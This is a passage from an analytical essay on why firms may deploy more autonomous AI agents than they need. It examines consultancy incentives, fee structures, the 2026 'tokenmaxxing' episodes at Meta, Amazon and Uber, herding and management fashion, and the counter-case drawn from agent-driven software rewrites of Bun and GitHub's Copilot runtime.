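Google has been more open about spending money on its partners. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced a $750 million fund for consultancies, software firms and resellers. The fund pays for assessments of where AI would be valuable to a client, agent prototypes, Google engineers who work alongside the consultants, and "usage incentives" to speed up adoption among partners and their customers. Bloomberg (2026) reports that Google will spend the money over 12 months, partly to co-fund client projects and pre-sales work.

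In credence-goods terms, Google is subsidising both the diagnosis of what a client needs and one of the treatments. It has not published how much each firm will receive or how the usage incentives work. If a consultancy is paid when its clients use more of Google's models, it benefits, as Google does, when agents run in long loops. If the incentives are discounts for clients, the consultancy gains only indirectly.

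Revenue from clients is probably a bigger reason for consultancies to recommend agents than Google's fund is. The Next Web's *Google puts $750 million behind the consultants it needs* (2026) reports that partners earn up to $7.05 for every $1 that customers spend on Google Cloud. PwC and KPMG also expect clients to provide the return on their own investments, which The Next Web puts at $400 million and $100 million, together equal to two-thirds of Google's fund.

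Some consultancies also have a stake in a company that deploys agents. In May 2026, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which sends engineers into businesses to build AI systems (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI owns a majority, and the investors include McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company. A typical engagement starts with a diagnostic of where AI can create the most value, and the same company then builds the systems. It therefore provides both diagnosis and treatment, which is the risky combination in the theory, although any client can see that a company with OpenAI's name on it is unlikely to recommend a simpler tool that doesn't use AI.

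The consultancies' position is harder for a client to see because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of their stakes. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reports that investors are guaranteed a minimum return of 17.5% and that their profits are capped. The Decoder attributes the guarantee to a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not confirm. That report was about the private equity investors, so the consultancies may not have the guarantee. If they do, their motive to recommend more than clients need is weaker, because an investor with a guaranteed minimum and a cap gains from additional sales only when the company's results fall between the two.

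Bain also has a more direct connection to the Deployment Company's sales. TechInformed reports that Bain's private equity clients, and the businesses they own, will get priority access to the two companies' joint projects.

There is at least one disclosed payment from an AI developer to a consultancy, but it is for evaluation, not for advising clients. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, which suggests that it sees the problem with paying its own evaluator. The payment is not direct evidence of what Accenture recommends to its other clients.

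### How the fee changes the motive

These partnerships matter mainly if the consultancy's earnings vary with what it recommends, which depends on how it charges. *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI* (Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, 2026) describes five pricing models: hourly payment, a fixed fee per project, a retainer for access to advice, payment by outcome, and hybrids of these. Brynjolfsson's Stanford laboratory has received a gift from Accenture, and the two economists held background talks with three Accenture executives. They say the gift was not for this study and that Accenture had no control over it.

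They analyze how to get consultants to work hard for a client who can't observe their effort. Pay should depend more on whichever measure of that effort is more reliable. In their model, if project results measure effort with four times the variance of reported hours, results should get a quarter of the weight that hours get. They don't model the choice between recommending a small system and a large one, but each kind of fee has fairly clear consequences for that choice.

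A consultancy paid by the hour has an incentive to recommend an agent programme when its staff are idle, since a bigger system takes more hours to build. A fixed project fee creates the same incentive if it is set higher for bigger projects. A retainer that covers only advice creates almost no such incentive, as long as the adviser doesn't expect to win the building work afterwards.

Outcome-based fees can reverse the motive. Suppose the client in the earlier example pays $800,000 if its problem is solved and nothing otherwise, and the consultancy covers the cost of building. The consultancy then earns $740,000 if a workflow solves the problem and only $50,000 if it builds agents, so it has a strong reason to try the workflow first. The client overpays for the workflow but avoids running agents it doesn't need.

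Roughly a quarter of McKinsey's global fees came from outcome-based pricing in late 2025, according to Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos. McKinsey and Google also plan to jointly fund some client projects under this model, in which the "client pays for the work based on the benefit of the work", as McKinsey's Philipp Nattermann told Bloomberg. Google's contribution weakens the incentive this pricing creates to avoid unnecessary agents, because it makes agents cheaper for the consultancy to supply. In the example, Google would have to cover more than $690,000 of the building cost before the consultancy preferred agents. The actual terms are not public.

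Outcome-based fees are also limited because, as the economists Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos point out, software can record a project's results very precisely without showing who caused them. An agent that detects fraud produces decisions that the client can check. But if profits rise after a company reorganises, the consultants, the market and the company's own managers may all have contributed. They therefore expect hybrid fees to last wherever causes are hard to separate. Hybrid fees keep some of the old motive to recommend more than the client needs.

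AI is making consultancies' costs harder for clients to see. A report that once took a team several weeks might now take one consultant a few hours, but the client receives the same slides and doesn't know what they cost to produce. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts stay honest because clients can infer their motives from their prices and costs. Hiding the costs undermines that inference.

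Ready-made agents have a similar effect. Deloitte says it has more than 1,000 of them. If reusing such agents cut the example programme's cost from $750,000 to $400,000 and the price stayed at $1 million, the consultancy's profit would rise from $250,000 to $600,000, while the workflow would still earn it $20,000. The client might well get a better system too, since other companies would have tested its parts.

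The Big Four accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are also moving into managed services, running clients' back-office work under multi-year contracts. Bloomberg Government reports that PwC wants these services to bring in 20% to 25% of its global advisory revenue, and KPMG wants 15% to 20% of its US consulting fees to come from them. Agents let the firms do this work with fewer people and higher margins. If the price is fixed, the firm pays for any unnecessary steps its agents take, so it has good reason to use a script when one is enough. However, long contracts also help the firms sell further services, and a client that has handed over its accounts department may find it hard to judge whether it needs those services.

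### The charge and the reply

A consultant makes the accusation most directly in Fast Company Middle East's *How Google's partnership with consultants could derail enterprise AI adoption*. The article argues that consultancies in Google's programme have tied their profits to how much AI they can sell, and will sometimes side with Google when its interests differ from the client's. Its author competes with these consultancies and admits to having permission to sell one client's products, Xerox's, to other clients. The article gives no example of a consultancy recommending an agent that a client didn't need. The author mainly worries that clients will become dependent on one AI developer and that consultants will put speed ahead of security.

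The consultancies can answer that they work with competing vendors. According to Constellation Research's *New tech, same enterprise playbook*, the four firms in OpenAI's alliance also partner with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and ServiceNow. Neely (2026), in *Consulting firms were never really selling slides*, describes neutrality between AI developers as one advantage large consultancies have over the developers' own deployment teams.

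This is a good answer to the worry about dependence on one developer, but a weaker one to the charge that consultancies recommend too much autonomy. A firm can be neutral about whose agent a client buys and still prefer that the client buy one. Some of these partners also sell simpler automation, such as Salesforce's flows, so the consultancies can earn money from that too, though they tend to earn less when the project is smaller.

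A second reply is that clients need the help. OpenAI says the limit on the value companies get from AI is how they build and run agents, and Accenture's Manish Sharma told Bloomberg that "AI is easy to try, but it is hard to scale". A company with a twenty-year-old order system and no AI engineers might waste far more money on its own than it would lose to a biased adviser. But the clients who most need help, because they have the fewest skills, are also the least able to tell whether the advice is good, which makes it possible for consultancies to recommend more than necessary.

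Reputation might keep advisers honest, since consultancies depend on repeat business. It should work well against undertreatment, because a client whose system fails will complain and may tell others. It works less well against overtreatment, because the client has a working system and no obvious reason to complain. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite theoretical work in which reputation makes such markets more efficient and other work in which it makes them worse.

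The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reports, however, that companies are demanding savings from Accenture and the Big Four as AI changes the industry. A finance director already questioning fees may also ask why a refund system needs agents. But pressure on fees could also make a consultancy keener to find bigger projects.

The best evidence in the consultancies' favour is that some publish advice against unnecessary agents. In *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise* (2025), written for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, Reeve and Behrens told companies to use deterministic processes and human oversight for work where small errors can be disastrous, such as assessing credit risk. They also advised clients to avoid vendors who won't let them test a product on their own data. Part of their argument was that errors compound over many steps, which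 carries less weight now because the models they tested are well out of date. Even so, Oliver Wyman was advising companies to buy less autonomy than it could have sold them.

KPMG's *Enterprise AI agents strategy* is a more ambiguous example. It says that agents are "not a universal solution" and urges caution where a company has poor data, disconnected systems or weak access controls. But its reasons for caution don't include the possibility that a simple rule would be enough, and it suggests agents for processing accounts payable, much of which a fixed workflow can often handle. The remedy for most of the problems it lists is to modernise the company's systems first. KPMG sells that work, so advice that may spare a client a bad agent project could still bring KPMG work.

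### Motive without measurement

No published study appears to have measured how often consultancies recommend agents to clients who would have done as well with something simpler. The case rests on the consultancies' motive, their partnerships and evidence from other credence goods. That evidence makes overselling plausible but doesn't show how common it is. The comparison with surgeons and mechanics is also limited, because large companies negotiate their contracts and can pay for a second opinion.

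Revenue figures also don't show whether clients needed everything they bought, because they include all sales, needed or not. Neely reports that Accenture earned $2.7 billion from advanced AI in its 2025 financial year, three times as much as the year before, while spending on strategy consulting as a whole grew by 2.3% in 2025.

A proper test would resemble the undercover studies of car repairs. Researchers could present several consultancies with a task that a workflow is known to handle, then compare the recommendations of firms that would build the system with those of firms paid only for advice. If the firms that build recommended agents much more often, that would be strong evidence of overtreatment. If both groups recommended agents equally often, the cause would more likely be what consultants in general believe about agents or what they think their clients want to hear.

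## The case that buyers' own managers and staff drive the excess

Managers and staff at the buying company may themselves create the demand for unneeded autonomous agents, because they are rewarded more for being seen to use agents than for using them well. A customer service manager who replaces a refund rule with an agent has something to present to the board, which would not be true if the rule stayed in place. A programmer whose employer tracks token use can raise the count by giving an agent pointless work. If so, companies would deploy too many agents even if vendors and consultancies stopped promoting them.

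The best-documented evidence is tokenmaxxing, the practice of using more AI to look productive, which spread through large technology firms in the first half of 2026.

### Meta, Amazon and Uber

Some executives openly encouraged heavy token use. In March 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) describes "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard that an employee had built by then. It tracked the token use of Meta's more than 85,000 staff and gave the top 250 titles such as "Token Legend". Over 30 days their total use passed 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per employee. The Information revealed the leaderboard on April 6, and it was gone two days later.

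Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken the leaderboard down and that the company had not asked for this. This confirmed that the leaderboard existed, but the token count comes from The Information. The claim that much of the use was waste comes from a few unnamed Meta engineers who spoke to Gergely for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. They said that many colleagues were running an internal agent for little or no result and that people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work.

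The cost is also uncertain. Munis prices the top user's 281 billion tokens at $1.4 million, or $5 per million tokens. At that rate, the month's 60 trillion tokens would cost $300 million. Gergely estimates $900 million at list prices, and possibly little more than $100 million after discounts. Model developers charge much less for text that an agent rereads, and Meta has not published how much of the total was rereading. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra use because records of staff working with agents could train its next coding model. If that guess is correct, some apparently useless runs had a value for Meta that they would not have for a company that doesn't train models.

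Amazon itself created some of the pressure on its staff to use AI. It wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. In May the Financial Times reported that some staff were running needless agents on MeshClaw to raise their token counts. MeshClaw is an in-house tool that can release code, sort email and act in Slack. Amazon had said usage would not count in performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were watching the figures anyway, Tom's Hardware reports.

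Later that month Amazon closed Kirorank, a ranking of activity on its developer platform Kiro. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly asked employees to stop using AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon confirmed the closure. Its spokesperson called Kirorank an informal tracker that a group of employees had built, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026).

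Amazon and its staff disagree about why the company shut down its AI leaderboard. The internal announcement said that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI tools. Employees told 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and expense, and some admitted to cheating. One had cheated after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* gives a similar account but places the complaint in a performance review. If that is accurate, at least one manager ignored the assurance that usage would not count. Nobody has published a figure for how many employees ran needless agents, but Treadwell's instruction suggests that some did.

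Uber's overspending is the best-sourced case, because a named executive confirmed it. In *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (Bratton, 2026), chief technology officer Praveen Neppalli Naga said, "The budget I thought I would need is blown away already." *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) cites reports that the money, which was for AI coding tools, lasted four months. Uber had encouraged use with a leaderboard that ranked teams. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said "that link is not there yet" between the rise in use and more useful features for customers, and that the connection was very hard to make.

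In June Uber limited each employee's token spending to $1,500 a month, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards*. By August Naga had announced the end of "the so-called tokenmaxxing era". Four times as many employees were using the most advanced tools, and the cost per token had fallen, partly because of better caching. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Naga did not say whether total use had gone up or down.

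Uber's case is nonetheless weaker evidence of needless use than Amazon's. The overrun shows that staff used the tools more than the company forecast, and the forecast may have been too low for tools that were improving quickly. Uber's executives have described high spending and unclear benefits, but not staff giving agents pointless work.

A fairly new engineer at Microsoft, who was afraid of seeming to use too little AI, gave the clearest description of such work. The engineer told Gergely about asking a model questions that the documentation already answered, having it prototype features that nobody would build, and using an agent "even when I know I could do the work by hand much faster". By the definition used here, that use of an agent is unnecessary.

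An engineer at Salesforce described a desktop widget showing a minimum expected monthly spend of $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Some developers met the minimum by asking the tools to build software unrelated to their jobs. Meanwhile, Salesforce was warning its customers against using tokens without getting results. The combined $170 a month per person is small, about 1% of a US software engineer's pay. These accounts come from a handful of anonymous interviews, which can show that people behaved this way but not how common it was.

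### Why counting tokens favours agents

The criticism of these rankings is based on Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the popular version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Before a company ranks engineers by token count, an engineer with a high count has probably found a lot of useful work for agents, so the count is some evidence of adoption. The ranking gives everyone a reason to raise their count in the easiest way, which is rarely to find more useful work. Managers can then no longer tell from a high count whether the engineer found good uses for agents or just wanted a high count.

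The easiest way to use more tokens is usually to run an agent, because it works without anyone's attention and rereads its history at every step. The ten-step refund loop described earlier reads about 21 times as many tokens as a single model call. Ranking staff by tokens therefore pushes them towards autonomous agents in particular, not just towards AI. Amazon's weekly target has a much weaker effect, since a developer can meet it by asking one question a week and gains nothing by leaving an agent running all night.

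The law also explains how executives can be right that their heaviest users are more productive and still be wrong to reward heavy use. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". At five times the output for twice the cost, each piece of work costs 40% of what it did before. But if a colleague spends as much on tokens without producing more, each piece of work costs twice what it did before.

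Amazon's engineering leaders accept much of this. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces a memo to the company's software engineers, published in October 2026. The memo called token use, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures, and explained that Amazon had relied on them because long-term results can be slow to arrive and hard to isolate. It also told engineers that work which doesn't benefit from current AI tools is "a finding, not a failing", which gives them an acceptable reason to decline to use the tools for that work.

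Yet Amazon kept the measures. In the memo, it justified them by saying that they have correlated well with the outputs that matter (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*). It advised managers to study the 10% of teams that use AI least, to learn why, and the 10% that use it most, to check that they deliver correspondingly more. That check is a good defence against Goodhart's law if managers judge delivery by something that agents can't easily inflate. If they count code changes, a team can raise both its AI use and its apparent output by running an agent on pointless work. The memo doesn't make clear whether the figures enter formal performance reviews.

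### Managers who copy their peers

Token rankings might lead a programmer to waste an afternoon's worth of tokens, but they don't explain why a manager would commission an agent for refunds, which is a slower decision with a bigger budget. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) offers an older explanation for that kind of choice. It showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy one another even when their own evidence favors a different decision.

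Here is an invented example of how it works. Half of all managers are able and half are not, and nobody knows which are which, including the managers. Able managers all see the same evidence about agents, and it is right 75% of the time. The others do no better than a coin toss. Two managers decide, one after the other, whether to adopt agents, and everyone later sees whether agents were a success. If observers take each decision as an honest judgement, this is what they conclude about the second manager:

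| The second manager was | Probability that the manager is able |
|---|---|
| Right, like the first | 64% |
| Right, unlike the first | 50% |
| Wrong, like the first | 50% |
| Wrong, unlike the first | 17% |

In this example, able managers agree with each other, so disagreeing with a peer is itself a sign of low ability. A manager who succeeds alone ends up with no better a reputation than one who fails alongside a peer, who keeps the reputation they started with.

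Suppose the first manager has adopted agents and the second manager's evidence is against them. With the evidence split, success and failure are equally likely. Observers will on average put the chance that the second manager is able at 57% if the manager copies the first and 33% if the manager refuses, so the second manager adopts the agents too. Scharfstein and Stein quote Keynes's remark that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

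The result depends on able managers tending to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, agreeing with a peer would not be evidence of ability, and the motive to copy would disappear. The motive is also weaker when a manager's pay depends mainly on results. So the model applies better to a vague programme to "transform" customer service, whose results nobody can judge for years, than to a refund system that the firm could test on last year's requests.

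Herding can also reduce the use of agents. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were all limiting employees' AI use by mid-June 2026. They may have been copying each other, or they may all have received large bills at about the same time. The model doesn't imply that the crowd is wrong. A manager who adopts agents only because competitors did may still end up with a system the firm needs.

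### Fashionable technology and executive pay

Abrahamson's *Management Fashion* (1996) describes how managers adopt current techniques partly to look competent to the people who judge them. Shareholders, boards and employees expect managers to use methods that are both rational and new, but they often can't tell which methods those are. Consultancies, management gurus, business schools and the business press tell them, and the recommended methods change over time. A refund rule that has worked since 2015 is rational but not new, so keeping it doesn't make a manager look innovative.

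Ping Wang's *Chasing the Hottest IT* (2010) tested whether companies benefit from being associated with fashionable technology. It followed 109 large companies over a decade, using press coverage and the companies' annual IT budgets. Companies that the press linked to fashionable technologies performed no better than others, but they had better reputations and paid their executives more in the near term. Companies that invested in fashionable technologies also had better reputations and higher executive pay. Their performance fell at first and later improved.

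The press result is the strongest support for the view that managers gain from being seen with a new technology whether or not it helps the company. But it is a correlation, and admired firms with well-paid executives may simply attract more coverage. The investment result counts against the critics, because companies that put money into fashionable technology did eventually benefit, on average, though that doesn't show they needed everything they bought. Wang studied technologies that predate agents, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on companies that announce agents.

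There is little evidence on how investors respond to such announcements. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all invested heavily in the technology they encourage their staff to use, Roytburg points out, so they have a reason to want demand for it to look strong. But Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, doubted that large technology firms' own use makes up a disproportionate share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Financial opinion had become more sceptical by July, when the credit rating agency Moody's recommended a more disciplined approach to AI spending, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad*. By that summer, announcing a cap on tokens may have made an executive look as modern as announcing a leaderboard had in the spring.

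### Orders from above and appraisals

Boards and chief executives can simply tell people to use AI. Roger Lee of Appian, which sells software for automating business processes, told Kelly (2026) that many executives and staff "have been told to 'do AI'", and that companies add needless complexity to processes that already worked well. Appian would gain if companies used more fixed processes. Kelly's article, *IT leaders need to stop 'pushing AI for the sake of AI'*, gives no figures for how often this happens. It also mentions that Accenture, which helps install OpenAI's agents at other companies, has told its own staff to stop using AI for unnecessary tasks because costs were surging.

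Meta's head of personnel, Janelle Gale, told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. In January the company changed its review system so that the best performers could earn bonuses of 200% or more. The expectation concerns impact rather than use, so an employee could meet it with one good script that a model helped write. But use is easier to track, because token counts are available daily and impact can take a year to show.

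Managers at Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, consider AI in performance reviews, but Tim Seamans, who leads its adoption of AI, says the company doesn't reward people for how much they use AI or how much time it saves them. Bonuses depend partly on company-wide results. Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, also reports that about half of Mimecast's employees have set themselves AI goals for the year, such as learning to build a team of AI agents. Managers receive regular reports on each employee's AI use and token efficiency. Employees who don't adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend to be rated below expectations.

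Company-wide results are hard to fake with pointless runs, so Mimecast's bonuses avoid most of the problem Amazon had. The individual goals are riskier. An employee who has promised to build a team of agents by December needs a task for them, and finding that a script is enough doesn't count toward the goal. Refusing to count time saved also has a drawback, because time saved is one of the few measures that would show whether an agent did better than the script. However, Seamans warns other companies against goals that dictate how employees should apply AI. The harm from one practice project is also likely to be small unless the agents go on to do real work.

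### How far the correction reaches

Supporters of usage targets reply that companies set them to break old habits. "Humans are rigid in how they do things", Luria told Roytburg, adding that most people won't try something new without an incentive. The analyst also thought Amazon's reported experience didn't sound healthy. These views are compatible, since a push may be useful even if it produces some waste. Scott Wu, whose company Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, calls tokenmaxxing "directionally correct" but says firms should rank people by output.

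Shopify, which makes software for online shops, shows what a better way to encourage AI use might look like. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, the earliest that Gergely knows of, when the tools were weaker and many developers needed persuading to try them. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, asked the biggest spenders what they were building. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It now cuts off anyone whose spending jumps within a day until they confirm that the spending was intentional, which has caught runaway agents.

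The account comes mostly from Thawar, who has an interest in its success. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, complained in September 2026 that some staff were producing "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then have to review. So Shopify has also had trouble with excess, even if nobody there was competing for tokens.

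The other part of the reply is that companies fixed their worst mistakes quickly. Meta's leaderboard disappeared within days of the first report, Amazon's within weeks, and Uber had a cap by June. A fault that companies correct within months can't explain years of unnecessary deployment, and a few months of wasted tokens might be a fair price for staff who know how to use agents. (The argument that overspending buys learning needs its own examination.)

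The correction was quick partly because of circumstances that most firms don't share. The rankings at Meta and Amazon closed after journalists exposed them, and Gergely was surprised that Meta had needed the publicity. The Financial Times would be unlikely to report on a similar ranking at a regional insurer. Technology companies also employ thousands of engineers who can recognise a pointless run, and at Meta they could read each other's prompts.

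Most companies, however, have very little tokenmaxxing to correct. *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* (Dina, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a provider of company cards and expense software. The top 1% of US firms by AI adoption spend $7,500 per employee per month on AI, the top 10% about $611, and the median firm $11.38. Even Uber's cap is more than 130 times the median. What happened at Meta and Amazon can't be typical of businesses that spend so little.

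Low spending doesn't rule out unnecessary agents. At the prices worked out earlier, a cached agent that handles all 10,000 of a shop's yearly refund requests costs $2,640 in tokens. In a firm of 50 people, that is $4.40 per employee per month, well within what the median firm spends. A manager could have commissioned that agent to impress the board, even though a rule and a clerk would have cost less once the firm counted supervision and wrong refunds. The token bill would be too small to cause the kind of alarm seen at Uber.

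## The case that heavy use of agents is a sound investment

Companies that use agents heavily often defend the expense as an investment. They accept that some of the use is waste, but expect it to teach their staff what agents can do, and they think a company that holds back will lose more than it saves. They give three reasons: a company can correct overspending but may never catch up after falling behind, the returns on a new technology arrive late, and models improve so fast that a general agent will soon outperform purpose-built automation. If they are right, an agent that costs more this year than a fixed rule for handling refunds could still be the better choice.

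### The argument against rationing

In *Our AI agent experience*, Mohen and Cohen (2026) tell companies not to ration their employees' AI use. They write that overspending is "recoverable next quarter, but being left behind isn't". They want managers to compare what a finished piece of work costs with and without AI, rather than ask how many tokens each employee should get.

One company in their portfolio needed a website, and an agency quoted $60,000. Three employees who had never built a website made it with agents in three days, for a few hundred dollars in tokens. Even if their nine days of work cost $400 a day, the website cost well under a tenth of the quote. A strict cap could have prevented that saving. But the agency was an expensive alternative, and a ready-made website builder might have produced an adequate site for about as little. Mohen chairs Neocortex Robotics and Cohen runs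 AI Economics, so both have a professional interest in wider use of AI.

By one estimate, an office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses about $6 of tokens a month. A cap on usage therefore mostly affects the few people who set agents to work on long tasks. Those people may be wasting the most or discovering the most, and a uniform cap doesn't distinguish between them. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* gives another reason to avoid crude limits. It reports that shortening the text that tools return to an agent can raise the total cost, while four more careful design changes each saved between 2.3% and 5.5%.

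Uber and Amazon corrected their overspending within months. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, caught an agent wasting $1,000 over a weekend. But another executive, who estimated that token spending had risen from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July, told Lichtenberg (2026) in *'You just hired a million bad employees'*, "We're not throttling back". That spending may have been worthwhile, but a fiftyfold rise in seven months shows how much a company can spend before deciding whether to cut back. Falling prices don't necessarily help, since companies have spent more in total as tokens became cheaper, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*.

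Mohen and Cohen cite an internal Accenture announcement that, from October 2026, the company would centrally fund $29 a month per person towards Claude and charge anything above that to a project. Accenture denies having set a firm limit. Under such a scheme, heavy use remains possible, but the project's budget has to cover the excess.

### Returns that arrive late

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why a sound investment in technology can look like waste at first. General-purpose technologies like AI require large complementary investments, many of them intangible, such as new skills and reorganised work. National accounts measure these investments poorly.

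A hypothetical firm of 100 people produces $10 million worth of goods a year. Ten of them then spend a year away from their normal work, learning to use agents and redesigning the firm's processes. Output falls to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10%, because the statistics don't include the new know-how as output. If the know-how later raises output to $11.5 million with the same 100 people, the whole increase shows up in the statistics as productivity growth, although part of it is a return on the earlier investment. Measured productivity therefore falls below the true figure and later rises above it, which gives the curve its J shape.

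Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected US data for intangible investments related to computer hardware and software, and found that total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than in official measures. Wang's study of fashionable technology, described earlier, found a similar dip and recovery in individual companies.

Poor results in the first year are therefore weak evidence against an agent programme, but they don't support it either, because a programme that will never pay off also starts with poor results. Uber's operating chief could not yet link heavier AI use to better features, which is consistent with both an early stage of the J-curve and waste. The J-curve also describes returns on skills and reorganisation, which token use doesn't measure. An Amazon employee who ran a pointless agent to climb a leaderboard increased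 token use without investing in either.

### Bun and GitHub's Copilot

The best evidence that autonomous agents can be a sound investment comes from two large software rewrites in 2026. One was of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes caused crashes and leaks. Another language, Rust, has a compiler that rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it.

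Claude ported Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days under Sumner's supervision. Sumner first spent about three hours with the model working out how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. Sumner then ran the same loop on the remaining files, with about 64 agents working at once at the peak. Before the merge, the new code passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks, and nobody had skipped or deleted a test. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed.

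Sumner puts the token bill at about $165,000 at list prices. TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing* gives the price of Claude Fable 5, the model used for much of the work, as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, the 5.9 billion tokens of new input cost $59,000 and the 690 million tokens of output cost $34,500. The remaining $71,500, or 43% of the bill, paid for rereading 72 billion tokens of cached text. Anthropic, which employs Sumner and owns Bun, did not have to pay list price and had reason to publicise a success. It also had a practical reason to want fewer crashes, because Claude Code runs on Bun.

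GitHub took longer to rewrite its Copilot runtime, the software that manages an AI coding assistant's sessions, tools and calls to models. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, a rewrite that "wasn't affordable before agents". The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them), and new releases continued throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the project used around $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's time, compared with an estimated year or two for a whole team.

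GitHub, which sells Copilot, advertised this as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true in a narrow sense, since Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other software. The $120,000 does not include their time. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime ran three to six times as fast as the old one in the standard configuration.

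The savings are hard to state in money. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* uses a figure of $300,000 per engineer for an older project. At that rate, three engineers for a year would have cost Bun $900,000. But the article also points out that such projects were usually impractical, so the alternative was not to migrate at all. Sumner says the same of Bun, whose team would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. Bun therefore got fewer crashes for its $165,000, rather than saving $735,000. Defenders can reasonably argue that this strengthens their case, because agents made possible a worthwhile project that nobody would otherwise have started.

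Rewrites also suit agents unusually well, because the old program serves as the specification and its tests show whether the new one works. With a new product, according to Engineer's Codex, nobody may be able to say in advance what "working" means. But Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, thinks it dangerously naive to expect a few engineers with AI to modernise a multi-million-line system in months, and knows board members who would love to believe this is possible.

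Both projects needed autonomy because nobody could have listed in advance the errors that hundreds of thousands of translated lines would produce. Sumner still limited it by fixing the order of writing, reviewing and correcting. When agents began to disrupt one another's work with version-control commands, Sumner had the loop's instructions changed to forbid those commands. The agents produced conventional software, which runs without them. The rewrites are therefore better evidence for using an agent to write a refund rule than for having one decide refunds every day.

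### Whether better models make fixed systems obsolete

An agent that handles refunds may improve over the next year, because the shop can switch it to a newer model without rewriting anything, while a fixed refund rule will stay the same. A company that spends $60,000 on a fixed workflow may regret it if a general agent can do the same job better a year later. The custom-furniture shop described earlier would gain the most from waiting for such an agent, because its rule settled only 7,000 of 10,000 requests.

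The argument is weaker for the kettle shop, because its rule already settles 9,500 requests correctly and a better model can't improve on those results. A workflow that calls a model at one step can switch to the newer model just as an agent can. Progress in models also makes purpose-built software cheaper to write and replace, as Bun's port shows. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said in a podcast interview that the cost of restructuring a system, which could once take years, has fallen enormously, according to 龙玥's Chinese account of the interview, *Codex主管Tibo*. If so, the owner of a fixed workflow loses less when it becomes outdated.

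Fast progress is mainly a reason to avoid long commitments of any kind. It supports using an agent where no fixed system does the job well yet, but gives a company little reason to replace a fixed system that already does.

### What a trial is worth

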